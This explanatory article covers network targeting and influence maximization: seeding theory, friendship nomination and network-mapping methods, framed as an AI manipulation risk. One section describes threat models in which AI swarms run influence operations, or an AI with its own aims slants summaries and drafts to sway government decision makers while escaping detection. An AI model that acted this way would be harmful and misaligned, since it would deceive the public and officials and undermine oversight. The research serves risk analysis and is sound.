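# Network targeting in AI persuasion and manipulation

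## What network targeting is and why it is studied as an AI risk

Network targeting means choosing whom to influence by their position in a social network, so that influence spreads from them to others. Health workers have done this openly for decades. In the "popular opinion leader" model, which some HIV prevention programmes have followed, staff ask community members who is popular, then train those people to bring up ways of reducing risk in ordinary conversations with friends. Staff go through popular people because their friends already trust them, and because each of them talks to many others whom the staff will never meet. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, describe the model as a cheaper substitute for mapping the community's network, since staff ask who is popular instead of counting everyone's friendships.

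The method does not depend on the advice being good. A company, a political campaign or a foreign intelligence service can look for trusted people in the same way, and can hide who is behind the message. Labour has been one limit on such efforts, because someone has to study the community, choose the people, win them over and keep the effort going. AI systems can do some of that work cheaply. Researchers therefore study how far a system that can model a social network could steer public opinion, or reach people in power through those around them, and what monitoring would detect it.

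### Nodes, ties and contagion

In research, a social network is a set of people and the relations among them. Each person is a node, and each relation is a tie, such as a friendship, a working relationship or one account following another. A person's degree is their number of ties. A hub is a person with far more ties than most, and a cluster is a group whose members have many ties to one another.

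In a network of five people, Ana is friends with Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli. Ben and Cara are also friends with each other, and there are no other friendships. A person's degree is their number of friends. Ana has degree four and is the hub, Ben and Cara have degree two, and Dev and Eli have degree one. Ana, Ben and Cara form a small cluster because they are all friends with one another.

A seed is a person whom someone reaches directly at the start, and from whom a message or behaviour may spread. Choosing a fixed number of seeds to maximize the expected spread is a computational problem called influence maximization. A seed's effect depends on what is spreading. In simple contagion, contact with one adopter can be enough, as with a cold or a piece of gossip. In complex contagion, people adopt only after several of their contacts have, which is more plausible for a demanding or unfamiliar habit.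 Suppose Ana is friends with Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli, and Ben and Cara are also friends with each other. If Ana hears some gossip, the other four may all have it by evening. But if each person takes up a habit only once two friends have it, seeding Ana alone achieves nothing, because each of the others has only one friend with the habit. If Ana and Ben are both seeded, Cara adopts the habit because she is friends with both. Dev and Eli never do, because Ana is their only friend with the habit. The habit therefore stays within the cluster of Ana, Ben and Cara, and two of Ana's four ties don't help it spread.

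The definition of the threshold also affects the outcome. Hsiao and Christakis define it as the minimum proportion of a person's contacts who must adopt first. If that proportion is one half, Ana alone wins over everybody, since she is half of Ben's friends, half of Cara's, and the only friend Dev and Eli have. The network and the seed are the same as before, but the outcome is the opposite. So a claim that seeding hubs works, or that it fails, is incomplete unless it specifies what is spreading and by what rule.

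Hsiao and Christakis distinguish a person's structural capacity to spread something from their willingness to adopt it, and a hub may well be cautious or slow to change. High degree is also only one kind of useful position. Network researchers also measure betweenness, roughly how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. A minister's private secretary may have few ties compared with a celebrity but still handle nearly everything that reaches the minister.

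### The two-step flow

The idea that mass messages travel through particular people comes from American sociology of the 1940s and 1950s. During the 1940 presidential election, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University followed 2,400 voters in Erie County, Ohio. They interviewed one group of 600 every month to learn what those voters read and heard and whether their voting intentions changed. Conversation with other people seemed to matter more than the political press. Elihu Katz, who later worked with Lazarsfeld, recalled in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that the researchers then began to suspect that everyday "opinion leaders" followed political messages in the media more closely than the people they influenced. If so, the media reached the wider public indirectly, through these opinion leaders.

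*The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (Katz, 1957) examines the theory that "ideas often flow from radio and print to opinion leaders" and from them to less active parts of the population. The fullest statement of the theory is *Personal Influence* (Katz and Lazarsfeld, 1955), which combines a study based on interviews with some 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about what influenced their decisions with a long essay on how primary groups (family, friends, close associates) affect mass communication. Most opinion leaders in this theory are not famous, and they tend to resemble the people they influence. A neighbour who reads the paper carefully would count as one. An influence operation, meaning an organised and usually deceptive effort to shape opinion or decisions, would therefore misapply the theory if it took it as advice to court celebrities.

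Critics soon objected that people often learn of an event directly from the mass media. This is a stronger objection to the two-step flow as an account of how news travels than to the claim that people turn to those they know when deciding what to make of the news. The dispute involves a distinction between reach and persuasion that matters for all research on influence operations. Reach is the number of people who see a message, while persuasion is a change in what people believe or intend. A message may persuade only a small fraction of the people it reaches, or none. Researchers who studied the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter therefore had to find out both which users saw the posts and whether opinions or turnout changed. Reach is far easier to count, so reports of such campaigns tend to focus on view and follower totals. Even sharing is weak evidence of persuasion,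 since people also share things they find ridiculous.

### The friendship paradox

Someone who wants to seed hubs has to find them, and a full map of who knows whom is expensive. A pattern the sociologist Scott Feld described in 1991 can help find hubs without one: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. The five-person network shows why.

| Person | Friends | Number of friends | Average number of friends those friends have |
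|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Cara, Dev, Eli | 4 | (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.5 |
| Ben | Ana, Cara | 2 | (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3 |
| Cara | Ana, Ben | 2 | (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3 |
| Dev | Ana | 1 | 4 |
| Eli | Ana | 1 | 4 |

The five people have 10 ÷ 5 = 2 friends each on average. Their friends have (1.5 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4) ÷ 5 = 3.1 friends on average. The second number is higher because Ana, who has the most friends, is counted on four people's lists of friends, while Dev and Eli are counted on only one each.

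An outsider who picks one of the five at random has a one in five chance of picking Ana. Suppose the outsider instead asks that random person to name a friend at random, and approaches the friend. Dev and Eli will always name Ana, Ben and Cara will each name her half the time, and Ana cannot name herself, so the chance of reaching her rises to (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + 0) ÷ 5, or three in five. Picking people at random and then seeding one of their friends is called friendship-nomination targeting, and the outsider can do it without seeing the network.

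The result holds for any network in which everyone has at least one friend and friendship is mutual. A tie between a person with *a* friends and a person with *b* friends contributes *b*/*a* + *a*/*b* to the sum that gives the friends' average. This contribution is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when *a* and *b* are equal. When all the contributions are added up and divided by the number of people, the friends' average therefore cannot fall below the ordinary average.

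In a ring of five people with two friends each, the method gains nothing. Its advantage also does not hold for every person (Ana's friends are less popular than she is), and real people asked to name a friend will not choose one at random. The more serious limitation is that the method finds people with many ties, which is little help to someone who needs the one person with a tie to a particular official. Still, the method means that a platform cannot prevent network targeting just by keeping its map of users' connections private.

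### Two goals and two kinds of threat

Network targeting can be used to shift mass opinion or to influence a few decision makers, such as a minister, a committee chair or the head of a regulator. To shift mass opinion, the operator needs to change many people's views slightly, or change enough views in the right place to swing a vote. The useful seeds are hubs, or perhaps well-placed members of many clusters. To reach decision makers, the operator looks for an intermediary, a person or organisation that passes influence on to the intended audience, such as an aide, a journalist or a lobbyist. The number of people reached hardly matters in this case, because a memo that one adviser believes and repeats may have more effect than a million views. The memo is also much harder for others to notice.

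Policymakers already treat both goals as a risk from AI. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says providers must always assess four risks, according to a guide by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One is harmful manipulation, which the code defines to include targeting large populations or high-stakes decision makers. Another is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

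Those two headings correspond roughly to two threat models, or accounts of who would do the harm and how. In one, people do the harm and use AI as a tool. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) take this view in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. AI swarms are sets of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt with little human oversight. The researchers argue that cost, speed and the difficulty of revising a campaign as it runs have limited operations with human staff, and that AI could loosen all of these limits.

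On the other account, the AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, the AI company Anthropic considers the risk that a model that powerful organisations use heavily could exploit its access to "adversely influence decision-making". The analysis explicitly excludes intentional misuse by people. Anthropic had already organised its February 2026 risk report around eight pathways to harm, including the sabotage of decisions within major governments, and it kept a similar pathway in its August report. A model in this position would hardly need to map a social network from outside, because the intermediaries are the staff who already come to it for summaries and drafts.

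The distinction matters in practice because the evidence appears in different places. People who run an operation leave traces in accounts, payments and infrastructure that a platform or an intelligence service can look for. A model with its own aims, working inside an office, might leave no evidence except slanted work, which only its developer or the office can examine. The two cases can also overlap. Schroeder and colleagues raise the possibility that swarms drift from the constraints their operators set, in which case an operation that people started would continue in a way nobody chose.

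### The chain that has to hold

For network targeting by AI to be a large threat, six things have to go right for whoever attempts it. The operator (a person or an AI system) must:

1. learn enough about the network, or find a substitute such as friend nominations;
2. choose the right people in it;
3. persuade them;
4. have them pass the message on in a form that still serves the purpose;
5. change an outcome, such as a vote, a law or a settled public attitude;
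6. escape detection for long enough that the outcome stands.

Success at one link is weak evidence of success at the next. A system may predict perfectly who is a hub but have no message that a hub would believe. A convinced aide may keep quiet or repeat the argument so badly that it does harm, and a minister who hears it might have made the same decision anyway. If each of six links holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds 53 per cent of the time. If each link holds half the time, the whole chain holds one time in 64.

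These odds are only partly reassuring, because AI makes it easy to try many times. A hundred independent attempts, each with a one in 64 chance of success, would have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But attempts by a single operator are not independent. They share methods and often accounts, so the discovery of one can stop the rest, which makes detection more important than the other links. Even so, detection does not always defeat the operator's purpose. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure because they reason that news of manipulation sows as much confusion as the manipulation itself would have.

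No one kind of evidence tests all six links. Mathematical theory deals with choosing the right people and usually assumes that the network is known. Measurement studies estimate how much of a network an outsider can learn. Simulations can run most of the chain, but the researcher writes the rules for how the simulated people change their minds. Field experiments on seeding test how to choose people and whether they pass the message on, mostly using health advice or useful information and without deception. Laboratory experiments on AI persuasion isolate the third link, and a few follow the message to another person. Studies of legislatures bear on whether access through intermediaries changes what officials do. Risk assessments by developers and outside researchers combine such findings with judgement about what AI changes, and trials of monitoring tools test only the last link. Only documented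 operations show the chain at work in the world, and the record excludes operations that nobody detected.

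## Theory of choosing whom to reach first

An organisation that can approach only ten people has to decide which ten. The computer scientists Domingos and Richardson raised this question about marketing, and *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) gave it the form that most later work has used. The influence of a set of seeds is the expected number of adopters, including the seeds, when the spread ends. Influence maximization means finding the set of *k* seeds with the greatest influence, given the network, the rule by which people adopt, and the number *k*.

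Real operators rarely know the whole network or the rule by which influence spreads through it. Assuming that both are known lets mathematicians study how hard it is to choose the right people, apart from the difficulty of getting that information.

### Two models of spread

The independent cascade model is a model of simple contagion in which each tie has a transmission probability. In each round, people who adopted in the previous round get one chance to win over each contact who has not adopted. Each attempt succeeds with the probability on that tie, regardless of what has happened elsewhere in the network. The process ends when a round produces no new adopters.

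In the linear threshold model, each of a person's contacts has a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Each person also has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and adopts once the weights of their adopting contacts add up to it. Someone with four contacts of weight 0.25 has a 25 per cent chance of adopting after one of them does, and a 50 per cent chance after two. Because the thresholds are random, some people will follow a single contact, and on average the second adopter adds no more to the chance of adoption than the first did. The model therefore doesn't describe complex contagion, although its name suggests it does, and it behaves very differently from a model in which everybody needs two adopting contacts.

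### Nine people and two seeds

Suppose nine people, A to I, use a platform where influence runs only from an account to its followers. A can reach B, C, D and E; F can reach C, D and E; and G can reach H and I. Influence spreads according to the cascade model, and each transmission has a probability of 0.5.

| Seeds | Calculation | Expected adopters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 4 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
| F | 1 + 3 × 0.5 | 2.5 |
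| G | 1 + 2 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A and F | 2 + 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 | 4.75 |
| A and G | 2 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 | 5.0 |

F alone is a better seed than G alone, but it is a worse partner for A. If A and F are both seeds, C, D and E each get two chances to adopt. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, so each person's chance of adopting rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A second seed with three followers of its own would instead have given three new people a 0.5 chance each. Someone who picked the two accounts with the most followers would choose A and F, which is a worse pair than A and G.

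### Why the exact answer is out of reach

A computer can try all 36 pairs in a group of nine people, but choosing the best five of 200 people this way means comparing about 2.5 billion sets (Stanford GSB, 2018). The number of sets doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since there might be a shortcut. However, Kempe and colleagues showed that a shortcut that always works is very unlikely to exist.

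The proof that influence maximization is hard starts from a problem called Set Cover. Suppose a city has many clubs, and someone asks whether some *k* of them together include every resident. No known method answers this quickly in every case. Draw a network with a node for each club, a node for each resident, and a tie from each club to each of its members along which transmission is certain. Some *k* clubs include every resident if and only if some *k* seeds can reach every resident. A fast exact method for influence maximization would therefore solve Set Cover, and with it a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. This makes influence maximization NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that family.

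*Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) notes that even the exact influence of one given set is intractable to compute under the cascade model. This matters less in practice because simulation gives very good estimates. Kempe and colleagues ran the random process 10,000 times for each set of seeds and averaged the results.

### Submodularity and the greedy method

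The overlap between A and F is an instance of a general property, submodularity, which is a form of diminishing returns. A function *f* of sets is submodular if, whenever a set *S* lies inside a larger set *T*, any further person *v* adds at least as much to *S* as to *T*:

*f*(*S* ∪ {*v*}) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* ∪ {*v*}) − *f*(*T*).

In the example, F adds 2.5 adopters when nobody else is a seed and 1.75 when A already is. G adds 2.0 in both cases.

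To prove that influence in the cascade model always has this property, Kempe and colleagues imagined tossing all the coins in advance. One toss for each tie settles whether transmission along it would succeed if tried. Ties that would succeed are "live", and a person ends up adopting if a path of live ties connects some seed to them. Once the tosses are fixed, a new seed adds only the people it can reach along live ties whom the earlier seeds cannot. Having more earlier seeds can never increase the number of people the new one adds. The inequality therefore holds for every possible outcome of the tosses, and so it also holds on average. The linear threshold model needs a less obvious translation, in which each person listens to at most one contact, picked with a probability equal to that contact's weight, but the rest of the argument is the same.

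Submodularity makes a simple procedure, the greedy method, work well. The method first picks the person who would have the most influence as the only seed, then the person who adds the most to that first seed, and so on until it has *k* seeds. In the example, it picks A and then G, which is the best pair. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher showed in 1978 that the method never does very badly on a submodular function, provided that adding a member never lowers the total.

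Let *L* be the influence of the best possible *k* seeds, and let *g* be the influence of the seeds the greedy method has chosen so far. Adding all *k* of the best seeds to those already chosen would bring the total to at least *L*, a gain of at least *L* − *g*. By submodularity, their separate gains sum to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them alone would add (*L* − *g*)/*k* or more. The greedy method picks the person who adds most, so each step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap, *L* − *g*. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of *L*.

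*Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, gives a more precise guarantee. With *k* seeds, the method reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the optimum. This is 75 per cent for two seeds and 65 per cent for ten, and it falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, about 63 per cent, as *k* grows. Using simulated estimates instead of exact values lowers the guarantee by an amount that can be made arbitrarily small.

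The greedy method can miss the optimum because it never reconsiders a choice. Suppose it must choose two people from P, Q and R, where P is certain to reach three people, Q three others, and R two from each group. It picks R first, because R alone gives five adopters, counting R. Adding P or Q brings the total to seven, but P and Q together would give eight. In general, no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/*e* of the optimum unless NP-complete problems can also be solved quickly.

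### How well the method does in practice

Kempe and colleagues tested the greedy method on a network of 10,748 physicists, with ties between co-authors. Under the linear threshold model, it reached about 18 per cent more people than seeding the physicists with the most ties, and over 40 per cent more than seeding those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Well-connected physicists may also be connected to one another, so seeding all of them is partly wasteful, as with A and F.

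Greedy seeding is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the maximum spread, and it usually achieves much more. Jankowski, Szymanski and colleagues (2018), in *Probing Limits of Information Spread with Sequential Seeding*, compared several seeding methods with the true maximum on six real networks of between about 1,500 and 17,000 nodes. In many of their settings, the upper bound inferred from the greedy result and its guarantee was up to 50 per cent too high. They also tested a simpler method, which seeds one person, waits for the spread to stop, then seeds the best-connected person not yet reached. This beat greedy seeding done all at once in 92 per cent of cases. An operator who can watch a message spread and has time to wait therefore has less need for elaborate planning.

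Computing time is also no longer much of an obstacle. Some fast methods run the spread backwards by picking a person at random, tracing the live ties back to everyone who could have reached that person, and repeating this many times. Each repetition yields a list of possible sources, and good seeds are the *k* people who between them appear on the most lists. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026) also reduces influence maximization to a coverage problem of this kind, and its running time grows little faster than the network does. An operator with a map of millions of accounts could find near-optimal seeds for the cascade model without a frontier AI system.

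Investigators can use the same mathematics to evaluate an operation afterward. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) divides the influence that coordinated accounts had within a cascade by the largest influence that any permitted placement could have had. A score of 1 means that the operator could not have placed them better. For retweet networks, where finding the best set is NP-hard, one of the benchmarks is a set of accounts picked at random. Theory gives a reason to take this benchmark seriously, even though it sounds very easy to beat.

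### A few more seeds

In the nine-person network, two seeds picked at random yield 2.85 adopters on average, compared with 5.0 from A and G. Four random seeds yield 5.16, so an operator with no knowledge of the network can do slightly better than one with full knowledge by approaching two more people. The example overstates the benefit of random seeding, because four of those 5.16 adopters are the seeds themselves. In a network of thousands, the seeds would be a negligible share of adopters, and random seeding would need another way to match targeted seeding.

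In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) proved that, for the independent cascade model on a broad range of random networks, either random seeding with a few extra seeds outperforms optimal seeding or optimal seeding itself achieves only limited spread. The 2018 working-paper version compared random seeding with an "omniscient" planner who knows the network and also knows in advance who will pass the message to whom. No real planner could do as well, so if random seeding can match this one, it can match any algorithm.

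Their basic theorem concerns networks in which every pair of people has the same chance of being connected. Let *d* be the average number of contacts and *c* the chance that an informed person tells a given contact, so that *cd* is roughly how many contacts each informed person tells. Let *s* be the number of seeds that the omniscient planner gets, which must be small compared with the population. There are two cases as the network grows:

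- If *cd* is greater than 1, then *s* + *x* random seeds do at least as well as *s* omniscient ones in the limit, as long as *x* also grows, however slowly.
- If *cd* is 1 or less, the share of the population that even the omniscient planner reaches shrinks to zero.

The proof again treats all the coins as tossed in advance. When *cd* exceeds 1, the live ties join a fixed share of the population into one giant cluster, and every other cluster is tiny by comparison. Seeding anyone in the giant cluster informs all of it. The omniscient planner does this with one seed and can use the rest only on small clusters. A random seed lands in the giant cluster with a probability equal to the cluster's share of the population. If *cd* is 1.5, that share is about 58 per cent, so five random seeds all miss it only about once in 80 tries.

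Even in a network with hubs, targeting them gains little over seeding a few more people at random. Suppose a star-shaped network has one hub and a great many other people, each tied only to the hub, with a transmission probability of 0.5. Seeding the hub informs half of them. One random seed is almost certainly not the hub, but informs the hub half the time, so on average a quarter of the people hear. With six random seeds, the hub stays uninformed only one time in 64, so the average reach is 98 per cent of the best possible. Random seeds can easily reach a hub because it has so many contacts. Akbarpour and colleagues extended the theorem to networks with very unequal numbers of ties, and found that when the inequality is extreme enough, the result no longer requires any minimum value of *c*.

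Random seeding needs only a few extra seeds in finite networks too. In simulations with 1,000 people and *cd* equal to 1.5, seven random seeds reached at least 95 per cent as many people as five omniscient ones. On part of the Facebook network, with nearly 4,000 people and a 5 per cent chance of passing the message along each tie, ten random seeds did better than eleven chosen by a standard measure of how far news from a person would travel. Kempe and colleagues had found a similar pattern among the physicists but did not emphasize it. With a transmission probability of 10 per cent, random seeding overtook the two methods based on centrality once there were more than 12 seeds, because the central physicists mostly reached people the first seed had already reached.

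This result implies that if AI makes it cheap to approach more people, knowing whom to approach becomes less useful, at least for messages that spread by simple contagion. But a deceptive operator who contacts more people also gives more of them the chance to notice the deception and complain, a risk that the theorem leaves out.

Another limitation is that the theorem assumes the message can spread until it stops, whereas a campaign may have to work before polling day. When Akbarpour and colleagues counted only the first one or two rounds of spread in Indian village networks, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match the targeted method. With four rounds, it always needed fewer than 7 extra seeds.

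The conclusion reverses for someone trying to stop a message. In the star-shaped network, persuading the hub not to pass on a false rumour ends the spread, while persuading a few random people achieves almost nothing. Akbarpour and colleagues conjecture that random "vaccination" could need to reach a fixed share of the entire population to work as well as vaccinating the best-chosen people. By this reasoning, a platform or fact-checker trying to contain a rumour needs a map of the network more than the person who started it does.

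Sadler (2025), in *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, sorts people into coarse categories, fits a random network model to them, and calculates a "seed multiplier" for each category, the average number of new adopters that a seed from it generates. The planner then seeds the category with the highest multiplier. This method requires far less detailed data than a map of individual ties. *Optimal promotions of new products on networks* (2025) considers people who can also adopt because of outside influences such as advertising. Unless such outside adoption is extremely rare, seeding well-connected people has a negligible advantage over random seeding. This result seems to apply fairly well to political opinions, since most voters hear about a controversy from several places at once.

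### When people need more than one contact

These results change if people wait for several of their contacts to adopt first. Suppose transmission in the nine-person example is certain, but anyone not reached first adopts only after two accounts they follow have adopted. Reaching A alone or F alone now yields one adopter. Reaching both yields five, because C, D and E follow both. F adds one adopter to an empty set and four to a set containing A, so returns are increasing and submodularity fails. The overlap that made A and F the worse pair now makes them the only pair that spreads adoption to anyone else. A and G yield only two adopters, themselves.

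The greedy method's first choice is arbitrary here because any seed on its own yields one adopter. If it starts with G, it ends with two adopters where five were possible. Random seeding also does poorly. Four random seeds now average 4.36 adopters, including the four seeds themselves, which is fewer than the five from A and F.

Kempe and colleagues conjectured that if each person's response to adopting contacts has diminishing returns (submodularity), then so does the influence of seeds on the whole network. Mossel and Roch proved this in 2007. If people adopt only after *K* of their contacts have, the condition fails whenever *K* is more than one, and *Past-aware game-theoretic centrality* (2025) points out that the influence of seeds is then not submodular, whether one counts a single round of spread or the full cascade.

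With fixed thresholds, no fast method can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the optimum on every network, unless every problem in the class NP can be solved quickly. Kempe and colleagues showed this by adding a very large crowd to their Set Cover network. Each member of the crowd adopts only when every resident has, so the seeds win over the whole crowd if they reach all the residents and none of it otherwise. Few real communities resemble this network, so the result mainly rules out a general guarantee like the one for simple contagion.

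Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, tested how far an informed planner could spread a behaviour by choosing seeds. Their method divides a network into "atoms", groups whose members act alike in every stable pattern of behaviour that the network allows. It calculates how many seeds would convert each atom, then assigns the available seeds to the atoms with the most members per seed. In simulations where people adopted the behaviour once half of their contacts had, this method achieved around 80 per cent of the optimal spread, compared with about 50 per cent for random seeding.

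Those figures come from small networks with many seeds. The main simulations had 20 or 40 people and between 5 and 15 seeds, so the planner was approaching at least a fifth of the population. The average for random seeding across the nine settings was in fact nearer 45 per cent, ranging from 30 to 60. The gap was similar in a second set of simulations, on networks of 40 to 90 people divided into distinct communities. The advantage also depends on the threshold, and knowing the network helped most when people were moderately hard to persuade. When they were very easy to persuade, the behaviour spread widely from any seeds, and when they were very hard to persuade, even the best seeds had little effect.

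*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a field trial across 200 villages in Malawi, which found that central farmers mattered and that the pattern of adoption fitted complex contagion. Thresholds also vary within real populations, and Akbarpour and colleagues suggest that their result may still hold if enough people will act on the word of a single contact.

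### Hubs and the easily influenced

The models so far concentrate on who sends the message. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, asked how much depends on who receives it. They simulated networks in which each person adopts an idea once a certain percentage of their contacts have. This percentage varied from person to person, so some were easily swayed and others stubborn (Science News, *The Power of Being Influenced*). Under most of the conditions they tried, a critical mass of easily influenced people drove the large cascades, rather than a minority of exceptionally influential people.

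If people adopt once a certain share of their contacts have, someone with three contacts and a threshold of one third adopts after one contact does, while a hub with 300 contacts and the same threshold needs 100 to adopt first. Even a hub that an operator has won over directly can start a large cascade only if enough people nearby have few contacts and will adopt after one of them does. If there are enough such people, many other seeds could have started the cascade too. Watts and Dodds did not rule out that influential people matter. Their results also come from simulations, and in 2007 nobody had good measurements of the networks through which people influence each other. But the results imply that an operator who could predict which people are easily swayed might gain more from that than from a ranking of hubs.

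### When people think about who else knows

In the cascade and threshold models, people respond mechanically. In *Spreading Information via Social Networks*, Awaya and Krishna (2024) modeled people who reason about whether others have also heard. This reasoning matters for anything that works only if others join in, such as a payment app or a protest. For one class of networks, they found that neither the shape of the network nor the choice of seed affects adoption.

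Their introductory example has three people in a line, 1, 2 and 3. A planner who knows that a new technology is useful sends a message, and each time someone passes it on there is a small chance *ε* that it gets lost. Adopting costs *c* and pays 1 if the technology is useful and all three adopt; otherwise it pays nothing. Suppose the planner tells person 1. Person 1 then knows that the technology is useful, but the message reaches both 2 and 3 only with probability (1 − *ε*)², so person 1 adopts only if *c* is no higher than that. If the message reaches person 3, that person doesn't face this uncertainty, because the message must have passed through the other two.

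Telling person 2 first does no better, even though the message then goes to 1 and 3 at once. Person 2 needs two separate messages to get through, and the probability that both do is again (1 − *ε*)². If the planner skips the network and writes to all three separately, each of them faces the same uncertainty about the other two. In every case, informed people adopt only if *c* is at most (1 − *ε*)², and all three then adopt with probability (1 − *ε*)³. If each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, the highest acceptable *c* is 0.81 and the chance of success is 73 per cent.

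The general theorem covers networks without cycles, with one seed in each separate part. Social networks are full of cycles, since two friends of the same person are often friends with each other. Awaya and Krishna give examples where the result fails with cycles or several seeds. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason for caution about reach than as a prediction that targeting is useless. For collective action, a message may need to convince people that others have received it. Awaya and Krishna cite a trial in India in which texts about candidates' criminal records had a negligible effect on votes unless they added that other voters were receiving them too.

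### When only one person matters

Kempe and colleagues allow each person to be weighted by how much their adoption is worth, and the greedy guarantee still holds. An operator who wants to reach a minister, rather than as many people as possible, can give the minister a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.

Suppose person I is the minister in the original network, the transmission probability is 0.5, and the operator cannot approach I directly. Seeding G gives a 50 per cent chance of success. Seeding A and F, the two accounts with the most followers, gives no chance. Two seeds chosen at random from the other eight people include G a quarter of the time, so they succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. Four random seeds succeed 25 per cent of the time. The operator would have to seed all eight to be sure of doing as well as with G alone. The few-more-seeds theorem does not resolve this problem,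 because it compares the total numbers of people informed and does not guarantee that any particular person will be among them. In a denser network, the message might also reach the minister at third or fourth hand, which would narrow the gap.

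## Measurements of how much of a network an outsider can learn

How complete an operator's map of the network must be depends on its purpose and on what is spreading. In the nine-person network, an operator who did not know that the minister followed G would have no reason to choose G as a seed. But one missing tie hardly matters when the aim is to reach as many people as possible, and under simple contagion a few extra random seeds can often replace the map. Researchers have measured how much an outsider can learn about a network from trial messages, surveys and, more recently, text that a language model reads.

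### Learning from trial messages

*Seeding with Costly Network Information* (Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2019) studies a planner who starts without knowing the network and pays for each query about it. An edge query reveals one tie of a chosen person. A spread query seeds one person and reveals everyone who then adopts, but not who told whom. A company could run something like a spread query by handing out traceable coupons and seeing who redeems them.

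Their algorithm for spread queries chooses the final seeds one at a time. It seeds random people in separate trials, records who adopts in each, and selects the person who appears in the most trials. For the next seed, it runs new trials and ignores any that reached someone already selected, so that the new seed doesn't duplicate the old one.

The algorithm relies on ties that carry messages equally well in both directions. In such a network, a message from Ana reaches Ben as often as a message from Ben reaches Ana, so a person who hears many messages that started elsewhere would also be good at spreading one. In the star-shaped network with a transmission probability of 0.5, nearly every trial starts with somebody other than the hub. The hub adopts in half of those trials and any other given person in only a quarter, so the hub soon stands out. This method doesn't work where influence runs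 only from an account to its followers, because someone who follows thousands of accounts but has no followers would hear many messages without being able to spread any.

Let *n* be the number of people, *L* the best possible spread from *k* seeds, and *ε* a tolerance that the planner picks. The algorithm's expected spread is at least

(1 − 1/*e*)*L* − *εn*,

and it needs at most 81*k*² log(6*nk*/*ε*)/*ε*³ spread queries. The first term is the guarantee that the greedy method gives with a full map, and *εn* is the price of starting without one. The number of queries grows very slowly with the population, but the formula is far too cautious to guide practice. For ten seeds, 41,536 people and a tolerance of 0.1, it allows about 138 million queries, or more than 3,000 per person.

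Simulations gave much more favourable results. Eckles and colleagues simulated spread on the Facebook network of the University of Pennsylvania, which has 41,536 members, with a 1 per cent chance of transmission along each tie. About 200 spread queries were enough to match greedy seeding with a full map of the network. When each seed cost 10, each query cost 1 and each adopter brought in 0.1, the most profitable plan used 4 seeds and 44 queries. Queries helped less when the planner had more seeds, which fits the finding of Akbarpour and colleagues that extra seeds can replace knowledge of the network.

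Some loss like *εn* is unavoidable when queries are few. If the only connected people in a large population are one small group of friends, random trials will probably miss the group unless the number of trials grows in proportion to the population. An operator looking for the few people around a minister has much the same difficulty, so the success on Facebook is little evidence that the operator would find them.

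### Asking people to name a friend

Friendship-nomination targeting needs no trial messages, and learning how many ties each nominated person has can improve it. In *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022), Ou, Buskens and colleagues simulated a planner who picks 15 per cent of people at random, asks each to name one contact, and seeds the named people with the most ties. Everybody in the simulations adopted once the same fixed share of their contacts had. The researchers varied this share from 15 to 60 per cent, so the spread was complex contagion for anyone with more than a handful of contacts.

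The method was tested on ten real networks of about 100 to 7,600 nodes. On the seven online networks, it nearly always beat a rival method that used the number of ties held by a random 30 per cent of people and seeded the best connected of them. In some settings, almost the whole network adopted with the tested method and almost nobody did with the rival. Random seeding with twice as many seeds still fell far behind in most networks. When people adopt only after several of their contacts have, a little information about the network can increase adoption more than many extra seeds.

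The rival method did slightly better on the three small offline networks, which came from two schools and an exhibition. In the primary school, most children had around 50 contacts, so there were no real hubs to find, and seeding a cluster of connected children also beat the method. Clustered seeds did better in a few other networks when thresholds were high, though very little spread in those cases. Ordinary friendship nomination matched the method in about half of the networks when given 50 per cent more seeds.

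Ou and colleagues did not compare their method with the best possible seeding, so their results don't show how much a full map would add. Fifteen per cent is also a lot of people to ask. In a network of 7,600, it means getting answers from 1,140 people and counting the ties of everyone they name. Field trials of friendship nomination, covered in a later section, have worked in villages and schools where a survey team can visit in person.

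### Estimating a network from questions about groups

A survey can reveal a lot about a network even if nobody names a friend. *Using Aggregated Relational Data to feasibly identify network structure without network data* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2017) uses questions such as how many households a person knows in which an adult has recently had malaria, typhoid or cholera. These answers are called aggregated relational data. If 10 of a village's 200 households have had one of these diseases and a respondent knows 2 of them, the respondent probably knows about a fifth of the village, or 40 households. Answers to several such questions also show which groups a person is close to. In one neighbourhood of Hyderabad, people who knew households with a history of arrest also tended to know households with a remarriage.

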